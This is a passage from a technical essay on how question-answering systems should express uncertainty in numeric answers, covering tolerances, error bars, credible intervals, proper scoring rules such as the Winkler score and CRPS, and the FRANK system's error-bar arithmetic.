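A population is also vaguely defined. Nuamah and Bundy mention the constant movement of people and those "in the process of being born". Bundy and colleagues add the dying and people in a vegetative state, and note that someone has to choose the moment of the count. They consider it "inherently meaningless" to ask whether an exact figure is correct until these cases are settled.

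Of the four arguments, only this one supports such a strong word. If there is no fact about whether the UK had exactly 63,000,000 inhabitants, a probability that it did has nothing to refer to. Nuamah and Bundy also say that current technology can't count a population to the last person, but a limit on measurement still leaves a true figure that nobody knows. A degree of belief can express that uncertainty, as it does for a remote digit of π.

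Whether a question is vague doesn't depend on whether its answer is a number or a name. South Africa has three capitals, one each for its executive, parliament and judiciary, so a question about "the capital" has no single right answer until someone says which is meant. The number of coffee beans in a sealed jar is definite, but someone who guesses 4,000 should still give an error bar, because a guess that is off by 50 is much better than one that is off by 3,000.

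Vagueness also doesn't rule out every probability for a population. A census removes most of the vagueness by fixing a date and defining a resident. Suppose the remaining doubtful cases could move the UK count by 5,000 either way. "Exactly 63,000,000" would then have no definite probability, but the 25% chance that the answer is within 100,000 of the truth would change by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, however those cases were decided.

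So the tolerance, like an error bar, has to be much larger than the vagueness in the quantity's definition. An error bar of ±100 people on the UK's population would be silly, because the population isn't defined that precisely.

### How far off the answer might be

The remaining argument justifies the rule. As Nuamah and Bundy put it, a probability shows how probable an answer is, but not "by how much the answer could be wrong". That is true of every probability, including the one for Canberra, but it matters only when the size of an error matters, as it does by definition for an estimated quantity.

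Stating a tolerance only partly answers this argument. Suppose two systems report a 25% chance that 63 million is within 100,000 of the truth. One has the narrow Gaussian belief, so nearly all of the remaining 75% lies within a million of 63 million. The other found 63 million in one of several databases that disagree wildly, and it spreads the remaining 75% evenly between 10 and 110 million. A government could safely use the first answer to plan school places, but not the second. The two reports are identical because they give only the chance that the answer is within the tolerance, without showing how far off it might be otherwise.

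A single probability with its tolerance is enough if the reader may assume a Gaussian curve centred on the answer. A 25% chance of being within 100,000 implies a standard deviation of about 0.3 million, and every other row of the table follows. Under this assumption, "a 68% chance of being within 320,000" and "an error bar of 320,000 at the 68% level" mean the same thing.

Nuamah and Bundy first say that it makes more sense to ask for the probability that the answer lies in some range than for the probability that it is exact. They then consider fixing the probability and reporting the range, which they think makes "even more sense" for the user. They don't explain this preference at length, but a good practical reason for it is that the system must know the tolerance before it can report a probability, and different users need different tolerances. A quiz-setter may accept anything that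 rounds to 63 million, while an official who distributes money per head may need a figure within 0.1%. The same error bar can serve both users, provided it comes with its probability level and they know the rough shape of the probability distribution.

### Numbers that are simply right or wrong

None of this counts against a probability for an exact number, where a near miss is worth nothing.

For legal limits, a probability is more useful than an error bar. *norregel* (2026) tests whether language models know the numbers set by Norwegian law, such as ages and percentages. Its scoring program accepts an answer only if it matches the official value to within a millionth, a tolerance that just allows for the way computers store numbers. The program sorts wrong answers by type, regardless of their distance from the correct value, and counts an answer as outdated if it matches an earlier version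 of the law. If a law had raised an age limit from 16 to 18, "16" would be outdated and "17" would simply be wrong, although 17 is closer. An answer of "17, give or take 1" would have no legal use, whereas "18, 90%" would help the user decide whether to look the limit up.

*Probability Is Not Enough* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes the same approach to mathematical answers. It labels each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't, and defines confidence as an estimate of the probability that the label is 1. The method runs a second model over the first one's reasoning and counts the tokens at which the two models' next-token predictions differ strongly. Confidence falls linearly from 95% when there are no such tokens to 5% when there are ten or more. In tests of eight open models on four sets of mathematics problems, three of them from American school competitions, the average expected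 calibration error (ECE) was 13 points, compared with 35 when the models stated a percentage themselves. The method doesn't take into account how far a wrong answer is from the right one.

Years are also usually exact numbers, and a tolerance meant for quantities is far too loose for them. *EvoChart* (2024), a test of how well models read charts, criticises earlier tests for accepting any numeric answer within 5%, so that 1995 is accepted when the correct year is 2008. Even 1908 would be accepted, because 5% of 2008 is about 100 years. *ChartQAPro* (2025), another chart test, keeps the 5% margin for other numbers but requires an exact match for years.

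But a year can also be an estimate. *Can Pre-trained Vision and Language Models Answer Visual Information-Seeking Questions?* (2023) allows an error of one year in dates, because historians can often only estimate when an event happened. Anybody can check the date of the Treaty of Versailles, but the date a medieval bridge was built may be known only approximately, in which case it is natural to report it as "about 1340, give or take 15 years".

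Whether a number should be reported with a probability or an error bar also depends on where it comes from. *EvoChart* requires an exact match when a chart has the value printed on it and allows 5% error when the model has to judge the value from the height of a bar. Similarly, "What population figure did the 2011 UK census publish?" has one right answer, 63,182,000, and a system that is unsure it remembers the figure correctly could reasonably report "63,182,000, 60%". "How many people lived in the UK in 2011?" asks for an estimated quantity. Both answers might contain the same digits, so a system has to decide from the question which kind of report to give.

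### Tolerances that nobody states

One might object that "63 million" already has a tolerance, because nobody who rounds to the nearest million means exactly 63,000,000. O'Hara and Bylander, in *Numeric Query Answering on the Web*, used this idea in a system that compares figures from different websites. The system treats "2100 grams" as anything from 2,050 to 2,150 grams and "2110 grams" as anything from 2,105 to 2,115. Two sources that seem to disagree may therefore support each other.

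Read this way, "63 million" means between 62.5 and 63.5 million, and on the narrow belief it has an 88% chance of being right. That probability is meaningful, but it depends on how the estimate is formatted, even when the system has the same information. If the system prints "63.0 million", the implied range is 62.95 to 63.05 million and the probability falls to 12%. At "63.00 million" it is about 1%.

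Users can't rely on the convention either. O'Hara and Bylander accept that a number's digits can understate or overstate its precision, since "1000 meters" may mean exactly 1,000 metres and "123.45 miles" may not be accurate to a hundredth of a mile. Computers very often overstate precision, because they print whatever digits a calculation produces. In a screenshot that Bundy and colleagues include, FRANK predicts that Ghana will have 30,034,356.64 people in 2021. The digits imply accuracy to a hundredth of a person, but the error bar is about 32 million either way, larger than the answer itself.

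People who write tests for AI systems face this problem because they must mark numeric answers right or wrong. The instructions for the automatic grader in OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, required answers to match the reference answer to the last significant figure. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) replaced that requirement with an explicit range for each numeric question. For the longitude of Lilongwe, the reference answer is 33.7738 degrees, and the grader now accepts anything from 33.7586 to 33.8022, a range more than 400 times as wide as the last digit implies. After this change, the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same 1,073 questions rose from 56.5% to 58.4%.

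Some answers are hard to grade as right or wrong. The reference answer for the number of stars that the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour was 200. One model answered that she could classify three a minute, or 180 an hour, which is 10% too low. The grader gave inconsistent verdicts on approximately correct answers like this one, which is understandable because the question doesn't specify how close an answer must be.

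Tolerances also vary widely from one test to another. *ChartAgent* (2025), which describes a system that answers questions about charts, lists about ten earlier tests and systems that all use a tolerance of 5%. *SpatialBench* (2025) tests AI agents on the analysis of biological data, and in one example the right answer is 1,374,915 cells and the tolerance is 50 cells, or about 0.004%. Both choices are sensible, because reading a bar chart by eye is imprecise, while two competent analysts who filter the same data in a slightly different order should get almost the same count.

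On the narrow belief, however, "63 million" is practically certain to be right under the 5% tolerance and has about a 0.6% chance of being right under the tolerance from the cell count. *ChartAgent* reports higher accuracy for the models it compares when the tolerance widens to 10% or 15%. Its own system stays in first place throughout, so a ranking of models may stay the same even when a change of tolerance alters their accuracy. Stated confidence also has to change with the tolerance, because a model that learned to be well calibrated under a 5% tolerance would be badly overconfident under a stricter one.

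### LifeEval: the same guess at four tolerances

A probability for an estimated quantity has a definite meaning and can be tested if the question includes a tolerance. Michael and colleagues included one in LifeEval, the only question set in their comparison of 11 models that asks for estimates. Each question gives an American's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death, then states the probability that the guess is within a given radius of the truth (1, 5, 10 or 20 years).

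The correct probability comes from the US Social Security Administration's life tables. For each sex, these give the probability q<sub>i</sub> that somebody who reaches age i will die at that age. For a person who has reached age a, a guess of k and a radius of r, the probability of being right is

p = Σ<sub>i from k−r to k+r</sub> S<sub>i</sub> × q<sub>i</sub>, where S<sub>i</sub> = (1 − q<sub>a</sub>) × (1 − q<sub>a+1</sub>) × … × (1 − q<sub>i−1</sub>).

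S<sub>i</sub> is the chance of surviving from age a to age i, and it equals 1 when i = a. Each term is the chance of reaching a given age and dying at it, and the sum covers every age that would count as right. As an invented example, suppose a woman has reached 98, and her chances of dying at 98, 99 and 100, if she reaches each age, are 30%, 35% and 40%. A guess of 99 with a radius of one year covers all three ages, so its probability of being right is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.35 + 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.40, or about 73%.

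This design is unusual in that it lets the tester know the correct probability for every guess and compare it directly with the stated one, instead of judging calibration from how many answers turn out right.

At the one-year radius, the models stated 34.2% confidence on average, while the correct probability was 9.6%. Overconfidence shrank as the radius grew, and at the 20-year radius the models were underconfident, stating 80.5% when the correct probability was 92.0%. From the narrowest radius to the widest, the correct probability rose by 82 points, but stated confidence rose by only 46. This is the hard-easy effect again, produced here by changing only the tolerance.

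The models' guesses were good. Averaged over all four radii, the five reasoning models were right 54.2% of the time and the six chat models 52.8%, while the best possible guesses would be right 56.8% of the time. The models were worse at adjusting their confidence to the radius, and some barely adjusted it. Claude Haiku 3 stated 80% confidence on average, and its confidence hardly changed when a narrower radius or a younger starting age lowered the best achievable probability. For every point that probability fell, its overconfidence rose by almost exactly a point, compared with about a twentieth of a point for DeepSeek-R1. The correlation between stated and correct probabilities averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models.

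Some of that success could come from memory, since the life tables are public. Michael and colleagues used another model to search the replies for signs of recall. It found strong evidence in 22% of them, including about 71% of those from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But only one of Claude Sonnet 3.7's 751 replies showed strong evidence of recall, and its ECE was still just 4 points. Replies with no sign of recall were also overconfident at the narrow radii. So models can take a tolerance into account without having memorised the answers, although many of those tested, all from 2025 or earlier, did this poorly.

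### The rule as far as it holds

The 2020 version of the rule, that a probability "would not be meaningful" for numeric answers, is too broad. It wrongly covers legal limits, sums, most dates and small counts, and a tolerance can make a probability meaningful even for a population. Nuamah and Bundy are right about the cases FRANK was built for, where the rule can be quite strict. A probability that an estimated quantity is correct has no definite meaning until someone states the tolerance, and even then it doesn't show how large the error could be if the answer falls outside it. A system that doesn't know what tolerance its user needs should therefore give an error bar for an estimate, unless its belief is split between several widely separated values. It should give a probability for an exact number.

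## What an error bar says

A *credible interval* is a range that contains the true value with a chosen probability, called the *level*, given what the system believes. This reverses the procedure for a tolerance, in which the system chooses a range and reports its probability.

The narrow belief about the UK's population is a Gaussian with a mean of 63 million and a standard deviation of 0.32 million. It can be correctly reported as 63 ± 0.22 million (a 50% interval), 63 ± 0.53 million (a 90% interval) or 63 ± 0.82 million (a 99% interval).

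An error bar therefore still involves a probability, and it is incomplete unless its level is stated, just as a probability is incomplete without a tolerance. "63 million, give or take 0.63 million" fits the narrow belief at the 95% level, but it also fits the belief with ten times the standard deviation at the 16% level. FRANK's bars extend one standard deviation each way, so their level is 68% if the belief is Gaussian.

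Even a stated level doesn't determine the range, because many ranges contain 90% of the probability. *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2020) compares the usual choices. The *equal-tailed interval* leaves 5% of the probability below it and 5% above it, while the *shortest interval* is the narrowest range that contains 90%. The two are identical for a Gaussian but differ for a lopsided belief. The *modal interval* instead has a fixed width and is the range of that width with the highest probability. If an answer counts as right when it is within 100,000 people of the true number, the answer most likely to count as right is the middle of the modal interval 200,000 people wide.

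### Five ranges from nine weighings

Authors use error bars to show several different quantities. Suppose a farmer weighs a ram nine times. The ram won't stand still, so the readings vary. They are 58, 60, 62, 62, 63, 64, 64, 66 and 68 kg, and their mean is 63 kg.

| Range | Calculation | Result (kg) | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 63 ± 3 | 60 to 66 | How much single readings vary |
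| Standard error | 63 ± 3/√9 | 62 to 64 | How much the average of nine readings would vary |
| 95% confidence interval | 63 ± 2.31 × 1 | 60.7 to 65.3 | The result of a method that captures the true weight in 95% of repeated experiments |
| 95% credible interval | 64 ± 1.96 × 0.89 | 62.2 to 65.8 | Where the true weight is 95% likely to be, given the readings and what the farmer knows about the breed |
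| 95% prediction interval | 63 ± 2.31 × 3 × √(1 + 1/9) | 55.7 to 70.3 | Where the next reading is likely to fall |

The squared distances of the readings from their mean of 63 kg add up to 72. Dividing by 8 (one less than the number of readings, because the mean comes from the same data) and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 3 kg. This describes the spread of the readings, so it stays at about 3 kg however often the farmer repeats the weighing. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of readings, so after 900 weighings it would be 0.1 kg. *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean* (Habibzadeh, 2025) likewise explains that the standard deviation shows the dispersion of the data and the standard error shows the precision of the mean.

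The confidence level of a one-standard-error bar depends on the number of readings. Motulsky (2014), in *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics*, notes that such a bar is a 68% confidence interval for a large sample but only a 58% one for three readings. For nine readings it is about 65%. The 95% interval for nine readings uses a multiplier of 2.31 instead of the Gaussian 1.96 to correct for this, because nine readings give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

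The credible interval also uses other knowledge. Suppose the farmer knows that rams of this breed and age average 68 kg, with a standard deviation of 2 kg, and for simplicity treats the 3 kg variation between readings as exact. Each piece of evidence counts in proportion to one over its squared uncertainty, so the average of the readings counts 1 and the breed average counts 1/4. The combined estimate is (63 × 1 + 68 × 0.25)/1.25 = 64 kg, with a standard deviation of 1/√1.25, or 0.89 kg. A farmer who knew nothing about the breed and considered every weight equally likely beforehand would get 60.7 to 65.3 kg, the same range as the confidence interval.

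The prediction interval combines uncertainty about the ram's weight with the variation of a single reading. It is the right error bar for a future observation, such as tomorrow's reading on the same scale, but it is far too wide for the ram's weight, which is fixed.

Only the credible interval directly answers the question "How far off might this answer be?", because that question is about a fixed fact in light of the available evidence. The interval can also account for errors that repeated measurements don't reveal. If the scale reads 2 kg too heavy, all nine readings share the error and averaging doesn't remove it. A farmer who suspects an error of about that size should replace the 1 kg standard error with √(1² + 2²), or about 2.2 kg. A question-answering system has the same problem when nine websites have copied one wrong figure.

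### Why a confidence interval can mislead

The 95% in a 95% confidence interval is the chance, before anyone collects the data, that the method will produce an interval containing the true value. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) stress in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* that this chance need not apply to the particular interval the method then produces.

They illustrate this with a lost submarine. It is 10 metres long, has a rescue hatch exactly in the middle, and releases two air bubbles from random points along its length. Rescuers want to locate the hatch from the bubbles. Each bubble is equally likely to come from either side of the hatch, so the hatch lies between the two bubbles half the time. The stretch between the bubbles is therefore a valid 50% confidence interval.

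But if the bubbles appear 9 metres apart, they must have come from opposite ends, so the hatch is certain to lie between them. If they appear half a metre apart, the hatch could be anywhere in a 9.5-metre stretch, and the chance that it lies between them is only about 5%. The interval between the bubbles is therefore narrowest when the rescuers know least about where the hatch is. A 50% credible interval covers the middle half of the possible positions, assuming the rescuers had no prior reason to favour any location. It is half a metre wide in the first case and 4.75 metres wide in the second.

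A 95% confidence interval can even exclude every possible value. *Frequentism and Bayesianism* (VanderPlas, 2014) gives an example from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, in which a chemical protects devices from failure for an unknown time, after which they last one more unit of time on average. Three devices fail at times 10, 12 and 15, so the protection must have ended by time 10. One standard method estimates when it ended by subtracting the average wait from the average failure time, which leads to a 95% confidence interval of 10.2 to 12.2. Intervals built this way contain the true value for 95% of data sets, but this data set is among the other 5%. The credible interval is 9.0 to 10.0. VanderPlas adds that a confidence method based on a different estimate would give nearly the same range, so the problem comes partly from the choice of method.

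A credible interval requires someone to state what they believed before seeing the data, and two people may disagree about that. The farmer's knowledge of the breed moved the ram's estimate by a kilogram, which would have been the wrong direction if this ram was unusually light. With plenty of data and little prior knowledge, confidence and credible intervals usually almost coincide, so most readers can safely treat the census office's 85,000 people either way, at 95% confidence, as a credible interval. Some technical authors don't separate the two. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* describes a confidence interval as a range expected to hold a value "with a certain probability given what we currently know", which is the definition of a credible interval.

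### Absolute and relative bars

An absolute bar is in the units of the answer, such as people or kilograms. A relative bar is a fraction of the answer. The usual relative measure is the *coefficient of variation*, the standard deviation divided by the mean:

CV = σ / μ

The relative error bar for the narrow belief about the UK's population is 0.32/63, or 0.5%, the form Nuamah and Bundy used for their example. For the average of the ram's nine readings, it is 1/63, or 1.6%. The absolute bars, 320,000 people and 1 kg, can't be compared because they are in different units, but the relative ones show that the system knows the population more precisely than the farmer knows the ram's weight.

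Relative error bars work only for quantities with a true zero. A temperature of 1 °C with a standard deviation of 1 °C has a coefficient of variation of 100%. The same estimate is 33.8 ± 1.8 °F, or 5%, and 274.15 ± 1 K, or 0.4%. Dates have the same problem, since year zero is a convention.

The coefficient of variation also becomes useless when a quantity can be positive or negative and its estimate is near zero. If a system estimates a town's net migration at 20 people with a standard deviation of 500, the coefficient is 2,500%, and it would double if the estimate fell to 10. Reporting the estimate as "20, give or take 500" is clearer.

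### Where a symmetric bar goes wrong

A plus-or-minus error bar extends equally far in both directions, so it can include impossible values. For example, FRANK gives Ghana's population as 30 million plus or minus about 32 million, a range that extends below zero.

*Simulation-Based Analytics for Fabrication Quality-Associated Decision Support* (2019) gives the example of a new product that has failed one inspection out of three. The simplest textbook formula for a 95% confidence interval on its failure rate gives about −20% to 87%. Starting from the assumption that all failure rates are equally likely gives a credible interval of about 7% to 81%. This interval extends 26 points below the observed rate of 33% and 47 points above it, because there is more room above than below.

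When an error bar extends below zero for a quantity that can't be negative, cutting it off at zero doesn't fix the problem. Suppose a system estimates that two tigers live in a forest, with a standard deviation of three, and treats its belief as Gaussian. A quarter of its probability is then on negative numbers of tigers. Printing "0 to 5" hides the negative values without moving their probability to possible ones, and it's no longer clear how much probability the range is supposed to contain.

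A symmetric bar can hide the shape of the data even when every value it covers is possible. Motulsky plots one slightly lopsided data set in six ways. The individual points and the quartiles show the asymmetry, but the bar of one standard deviation cannot, because it is symmetric by definition.

The problem is worst when an estimate may be wrong by a factor of ten. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki et al., 2025) uses questions such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania, for which the reference answer is 10<sup>13</sup>, or 10 trillion. Someone who thinks this may be ten times too high or too low has a range of 1 to 100 trillion. No plus-or-minus bar around 10 trillion can express that range, because a bar that reaches 100 trillion also reaches −80 trillion, and one that stops at 1 trillion on the low side stops at 19 trillion on the high side.

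On a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies by ten, the range becomes symmetric. The answer is 13 and the bar runs from 12 to 14, or "10 trillion, give or take a factor of ten". Epstein and colleagues ask the language models they test to answer in this form, as powers of ten.

If the logarithm of a quantity has a Gaussian distribution, the quantity itself has a *log-normal* distribution, with a long tail of high values. That tail raises the mean above the *median*, the value with equal probability on either side. If 1 to 100 trillion is a 95% interval of this kind, the median is 10 trillion, but the mean is about 20 trillion. A system that reports such an estimate should therefore state whether it is the median or the mean.

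The choice of scale hardly matters when the uncertainty is small. Multiplying and dividing 63 million by 1.005 gives a range of 62.69 to 63.32 million, almost the same as adding and subtracting 0.5%. A logarithmic scale doesn't work for a quantity that might be zero or negative, such as net migration.

### Four ways to write the report

A system can report a belief about a quantity in more or less detail. Suppose it estimates from photographs how many people attended an outdoor concert. Its belief is log-normal, with a median of 10,000 and a 90% interval from 5,000 to 20,000.

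| Format | Report |
|---|---|
| Plus or minus | 10,900, give or take 7,900 (90%) |
| Lower and upper bound | 10,000, and between 5,000 and 20,000 (90%) |
| Several quantiles | 5%: 5,000; 25%: 7,500; 50%: 10,000; 75%: 13,300; 95%: 20,000 |
| Whole distribution | Log-normal, median 10,000, standard deviation of the natural logarithm 0.42 |

The plus-or-minus report uses the mean and standard deviation and treats the belief as Gaussian. Its range of 3,000 to 18,800 contains about 93% of the probability, so the level is nearly right. But there is a 6.7% chance that the crowd was above that range and only a 0.2% chance that it was below. Somebody planning emergency exits needs to know that the crowd is much more likely to be above the range than below it. Separate lower and upper bounds solve this problem and take no more space.

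A *quantile* is a value that the truth has a given probability of falling at or below, so the 5% and 95% quantiles are the ends of the equal-tailed 90% interval. Reporting more quantiles between them also shows how the probability is spread within the interval. Epidemic forecasters often report this way, and *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) describes how to score these forecasts.

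The whole distribution lets a user work out the probability of any range. For example, if the concert's licence allowed 15,000 people, there was a 17% chance that the crowd exceeded that limit. From the quantiles in the table, a user could tell only that the chance was between 5% and 25%. Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *OPENESTIMATE*, asked language models for whole distributions and let them choose the type. The models chose Gaussians, log-normals, or *beta distributions*, which stay between 0 and 1. Renda and colleagues think this was because Gaussians suit quantities like wages, log-normals suit start-up valuations, and beta distributions suit disease rates. But most users would struggle to interpret "0.42" in the last row of the table, so this format suits another program better than a person.

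Lower and upper bounds can also be worst-case limits rather than a credible interval. Wolfram's *Numbers with Uncertainty*, a guide to the company's mathematical software, distinguishes statistical uncertainty from "worst case" intervals. For example, a figure correctly rounded to 63 million lies between 62.5 and 63.5 million, and a calculation can carry both limits forward. The resulting interval is certain to contain the true value if the input limits are right, but it is often very wide because it allows for every input being at its worst limit at once.

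### Why coverage isn't enough

*Coverage* is the share of a system's intervals that contain the true value. Over 100 independent questions, about 90 of the 90% intervals should contain it, and chance typically moves that count by about three in either direction. A count of 87 is therefore consistent with 90% coverage, while a count of 70 shows that the intervals are too narrow.

If testers prefer higher coverage, a system can get the top score by answering every population question with "between zero and a quadrillion". Requiring coverage to match the stated level doesn't prevent such tricks. A system could give that answer nine times out of ten and "exactly seven people" the tenth time, and its coverage would be exactly 90%. Morey and colleagues describe a similar 50% method for the lost submarine. Depending on which bubble is further along, it returns either the whole ocean or a single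 point under the rescue boat.

Comparing average widths as well as coverage reveals crude tricks but can still favour the wrong method. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) simulated a quantity that was much harder to predict at some steps than at others. They compared three ways of drawing 95% intervals over 100,000 predictions, and all three had coverage within 0.1 percentage points of 95%.

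The first method adjusted the width of its interval to the uncertainty at each step, and its intervals averaged 4.00 units. The second used an interval 5.45 units wide every time. The third had the smallest average width, 3.79 units, because it shrank its interval to a single point when the uncertainty was greatest, so a user would see no error bar on the least certain answers. A tester who looked only at coverage and average width would choose this third method.

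### The Winkler score

The *Winkler score*, or interval score, measures width and misses together. For an interval from l to u at the level 1 − α, and a true value x, it is

S = (u − l) + (2/α)(l − x) if x is below l,

S = (u − l) if x is inside the interval,

S = (u − l) + (2/α)(x − u) if x is above u.

Lower scores are better. At the 90% level, α is 0.1, so each unit by which the interval misses adds 20 to the score. Suppose two systems give 90% intervals for another ram's weight, 60 to 66 kg and 55 to 70 kg, and a reliable scale shows 67 kg. The first system scores 6 + 20 × 1 = 26, and the second scores 15. If the ram had weighed 63 kg, the first system would have scored better, with 6 against 15. *FinBench* (2026), a test of AI forecasts of financial returns, uses this score for 80% intervals and calls the two faults "cowardice" (too wide) and "recklessness" (too narrow).

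The factor 2/α makes this a proper scoring rule. Raising the upper end u of a 90% interval by a small amount always adds that amount to the width, but reduces the penalty by 20 times that amount if the truth lies above the interval. Raising u therefore improves the expected score as long as the probability that the truth is above u is more than 5%, and the best u is where that probability is exactly 5%. By the same argument, the best lower end has a 5% probability of the truth falling below it. A system gets its best expected score by reporting the equal-tailed interval that it believes in.

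For a Gaussian belief with a standard deviation of 2 kg, the correct 90% interval is 6.6 kg wide and has an expected Winkler score of 8.3. Halving the width raises the expected score to 12.5, and doubling it raises it to 13.2. In Gneiting and Raftery's simulation, the right method also had the lowest average score, 9.55, compared with 10.64 for the method with the narrowest intervals and 16.09 for the method with fixed intervals.

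Brehmer and Gneiting prove that, among the proper scores for equal-tailed intervals, the Winkler score is essentially the only one that treats high and low misses alike and doesn't change when the interval and the truth shift by the same amount. They also prove that, for the kinds of distribution that matter in practice, no score makes reporting the shortest interval the best policy. A tester should therefore ask for the 5% and 95% quantiles instead of "the narrowest range you are 90% sure of".

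The score is in the units of the answer, so an average over mixed questions can be misleading. An error of a million people on one country's population would outweigh the errors on every question about weights. Epstein and colleagues avoid this by scoring powers of ten. A 90% interval from 12 to 14 scores 2 if the true exponent is 13, and 2 + 20 = 22 if it is 15. The score remains proper on this scale because taking logarithms doesn't change which value is the 5% or 95% quantile.

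The score is the same wherever the truth falls inside the interval. An interval of 60 to 66 kg scores 6 whether the ram weighs 63 kg or 65.9 kg. Testers can get a finer measure by collecting intervals at several levels and averaging their scores. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* does this and adds the distance between the median and the truth. The resulting score is proper as long as none of the weights used in the average are negative.

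### The continuous ranked probability score

For a whole distribution, the usual counterpart is the *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS, which *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) traces to a 1976 paper by James Matheson and Robert Winkler. Let F(y) be the probability that the system gives to the true value being y or less. If the true value turns out to be x, the score is

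CRPS = ∫ ( F(y) − 1{y ≥ x} )² dy,

where 1{y ≥ x} is 1 if y is at least x and 0 otherwise. Lower is again better.

The expression inside the integral is a Brier score. Each value of y corresponds to a yes-or-no question, such as "Is the population 63.5 million or less?", and F(y) is the system's probability for "yes". The CRPS adds up the Brier scores over every value of y. It thus scores a belief about a quantity as infinitely many beliefs about discrete answers, and nobody has to choose a tolerance.

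For example, take the system that assigns a probability of 1/3 to each of 62, 63 and 64 million. If the truth is 63 million, F is 1/3 for thresholds between 62 and 63 million, where the right answer is "no", and 2/3 for thresholds between 63 and 64 million, where it is "yes". Both errors are 1/3, so the score is 1/9 + 1/9, or about 0.22 million. If the truth is 64 million, the errors are 1/3 and 2/3, so the score is 1/9 + 4/9, or about 0.56 million.

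A system that gives only a number, with no doubt at all, gets a CRPS equal to the distance between its answer and the truth. This allows a direct comparison between answers with and without error bars. Gneiting and Raftery give a formula for Gaussian beliefs, which in this orientation is

CRPS = σ [ z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π ], with z = (x − μ)/σ.

Here φ is the height of the standard Gaussian curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) at z, and Φ is the area under it to the left of z. The table applies the formula to three reports of the UK's population, first taking the census figure as the true value and then supposing the true value is 66 million.

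| Report | Score if the truth is 63.182 million | Score if the truth is 66 million |
|---|---|---|
| "63 million" with no doubt | 0.18 million | 3.00 million |
| Narrow belief (σ = 0.32 million) | 0.12 million | 2.82 million |
| Wide belief (σ = 3.2 million) | 0.75 million | 1.79 million |

Judged against the census figure, the narrow belief does better than the bare number, and the wide belief does worse. If the true value were 66 million, the wide belief would do much better than the other two.

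When a system has no formula for its belief, a tester can compute the CRPS from samples. The score also equals the average distance between a sampled value and the truth, minus half the average distance between two independently sampled values. The first term measures error, and the second credits the system for spread. Without the second term, a system would do best by putting all its belief on one value. Like the Winkler score, the CRPS is in the units of the answer, so Renda and colleagues divide each model's score by that of a simple statistical estimate from five real data points.

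A more obvious score for a distribution, the probability it places within a chosen distance of the truth, is not proper. A forecaster maximises it by putting all the probability near the single most promising value, so a system trained on it would learn to report almost no uncertainty. Gneiting and Raftery tested this score on 16,015 two-day forecasts of air pressure in the Pacific Northwest. Each forecast came from five runs of weather models, and the typical error was 1.55 times the typical spread among the runs, so the forecasts needed wider distributions. They multiplied the spread by different factors and compared the average scores. The best factor was 1.62 under the CRPS and 1.72 under the Winkler score for 90% intervals. When the score was the probability within one millibar of the observed pressure, the best factor was 0.02, which shrinks a spread that was already too small to a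 fiftieth of its size.

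## How one system computes its error bars

FRANK attaches a standard deviation to every fact it retrieves, and each later step of its calculation operates on both. The Edinburgh group first called the system RIF (Rich Inference Framework) but renamed it because the abbreviation was already taken. The group's papers give enough formulas and figures for a reader to redo much of the arithmetic, and doing so reveals several mistakes.

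### Splitting a question until the facts can be looked up

Suppose a user asks in 2020 what the population of Europe will be in 2022. FRANK turns the question into a list of attributes, with "Europe" as the subject, "population" as the property, 2022 as the time and a blank for the value. It then searches sources such as World Bank tables and Wikidata, and tries synonyms in case a source uses different words. If no source has the figure, FRANK splits the question into smaller ones.

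The system can split a question by place, replacing Europe with a list of its countries, or by time, replacing 2022 with earlier years. It can also do both, so if it finds no 2022 figure for France, it looks up France's population in past years. Or it can skip the countries and reach the same answer from past totals for the whole of Europe.

The result is a tree with the user's question at the top and retrieved records at the bottom. FRANK works back up the tree, fitting a curve through each country's past figures to predict 2022 and then adding up the predictions. It passes each value up with its coefficient of variation, a unitless measure of uncertainty, because one tree may contain both birth rates and populations. At the top, FRANK multiplies the answer by its coefficient to get the error bar the user sees.

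### From six records to an error bar

FRANK starts with a *prior* coefficient of variation for each source, an assumption about the source's accuracy made before comparing any records. Nuamah and Bundy set this to 1.0, or 100%, for every source in their tests, so a record of 64 million starts with a standard deviation of 64 million.

Their worked example is the UK's population in 2013. One source returns two figures and another returns four. FRANK first estimates the mean for each source, using

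μ<sub>N</sub> = (σ²μ<sub>0</sub> + Nσ<sub>0</sub>²μ<sub>ML</sub>) / (σ² + Nσ<sub>0</sub>²).

Here μ<sub>0</sub> is the average of the source's own records, μ<sub>ML</sub> is the average of all six records, and N is the number of records. σ² is the variance of the source's records, and σ<sub>0</sub> is the prior standard deviation, about 64 million. Because σ<sub>0</sub> is so large, almost all the weight goes to the average of the six records, 63.917 million. The source's own average changes the result by less than one person.

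FRANK then treats that mean as known and estimates the variance. It keeps two running totals, a and b, and updates them with

a<sub>N</sub> = a<sub>0</sub> + N/2 and b<sub>N</sub> = b<sub>0</sub> + ½ Σ(x<sub>j</sub> − μ<sub>N</sub>)²,

where N is now the number of records from that source and x<sub>j</sub> are the records themselves. The estimated variance is b<sub>N</sub>/a<sub>N</sub>, so records that disagree widely produce a wide bar. The coefficient of variation is the square root of this variance divided by μ<sub>N</sub>. In the example, a<sub>0</sub> is 1 and b<sub>0</sub> is the source's average, about 64 million.

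| | Source 1 | Source 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Records (millions) | 63.9, 64.1 | 64.0, 63.8, 64.2, 63.5 |
| Average of the source's records | 64.000 million | 63.875 million |
| Updated mean | 63.917 million | 63.917 million |
| Coefficient of variation as printed | 0.0010% | 0.0017% |
| Recomputed from the printed steps | 0.10% | 0.17% |
| Recomputed with the full sum of squares | 0.14% | 0.33% |

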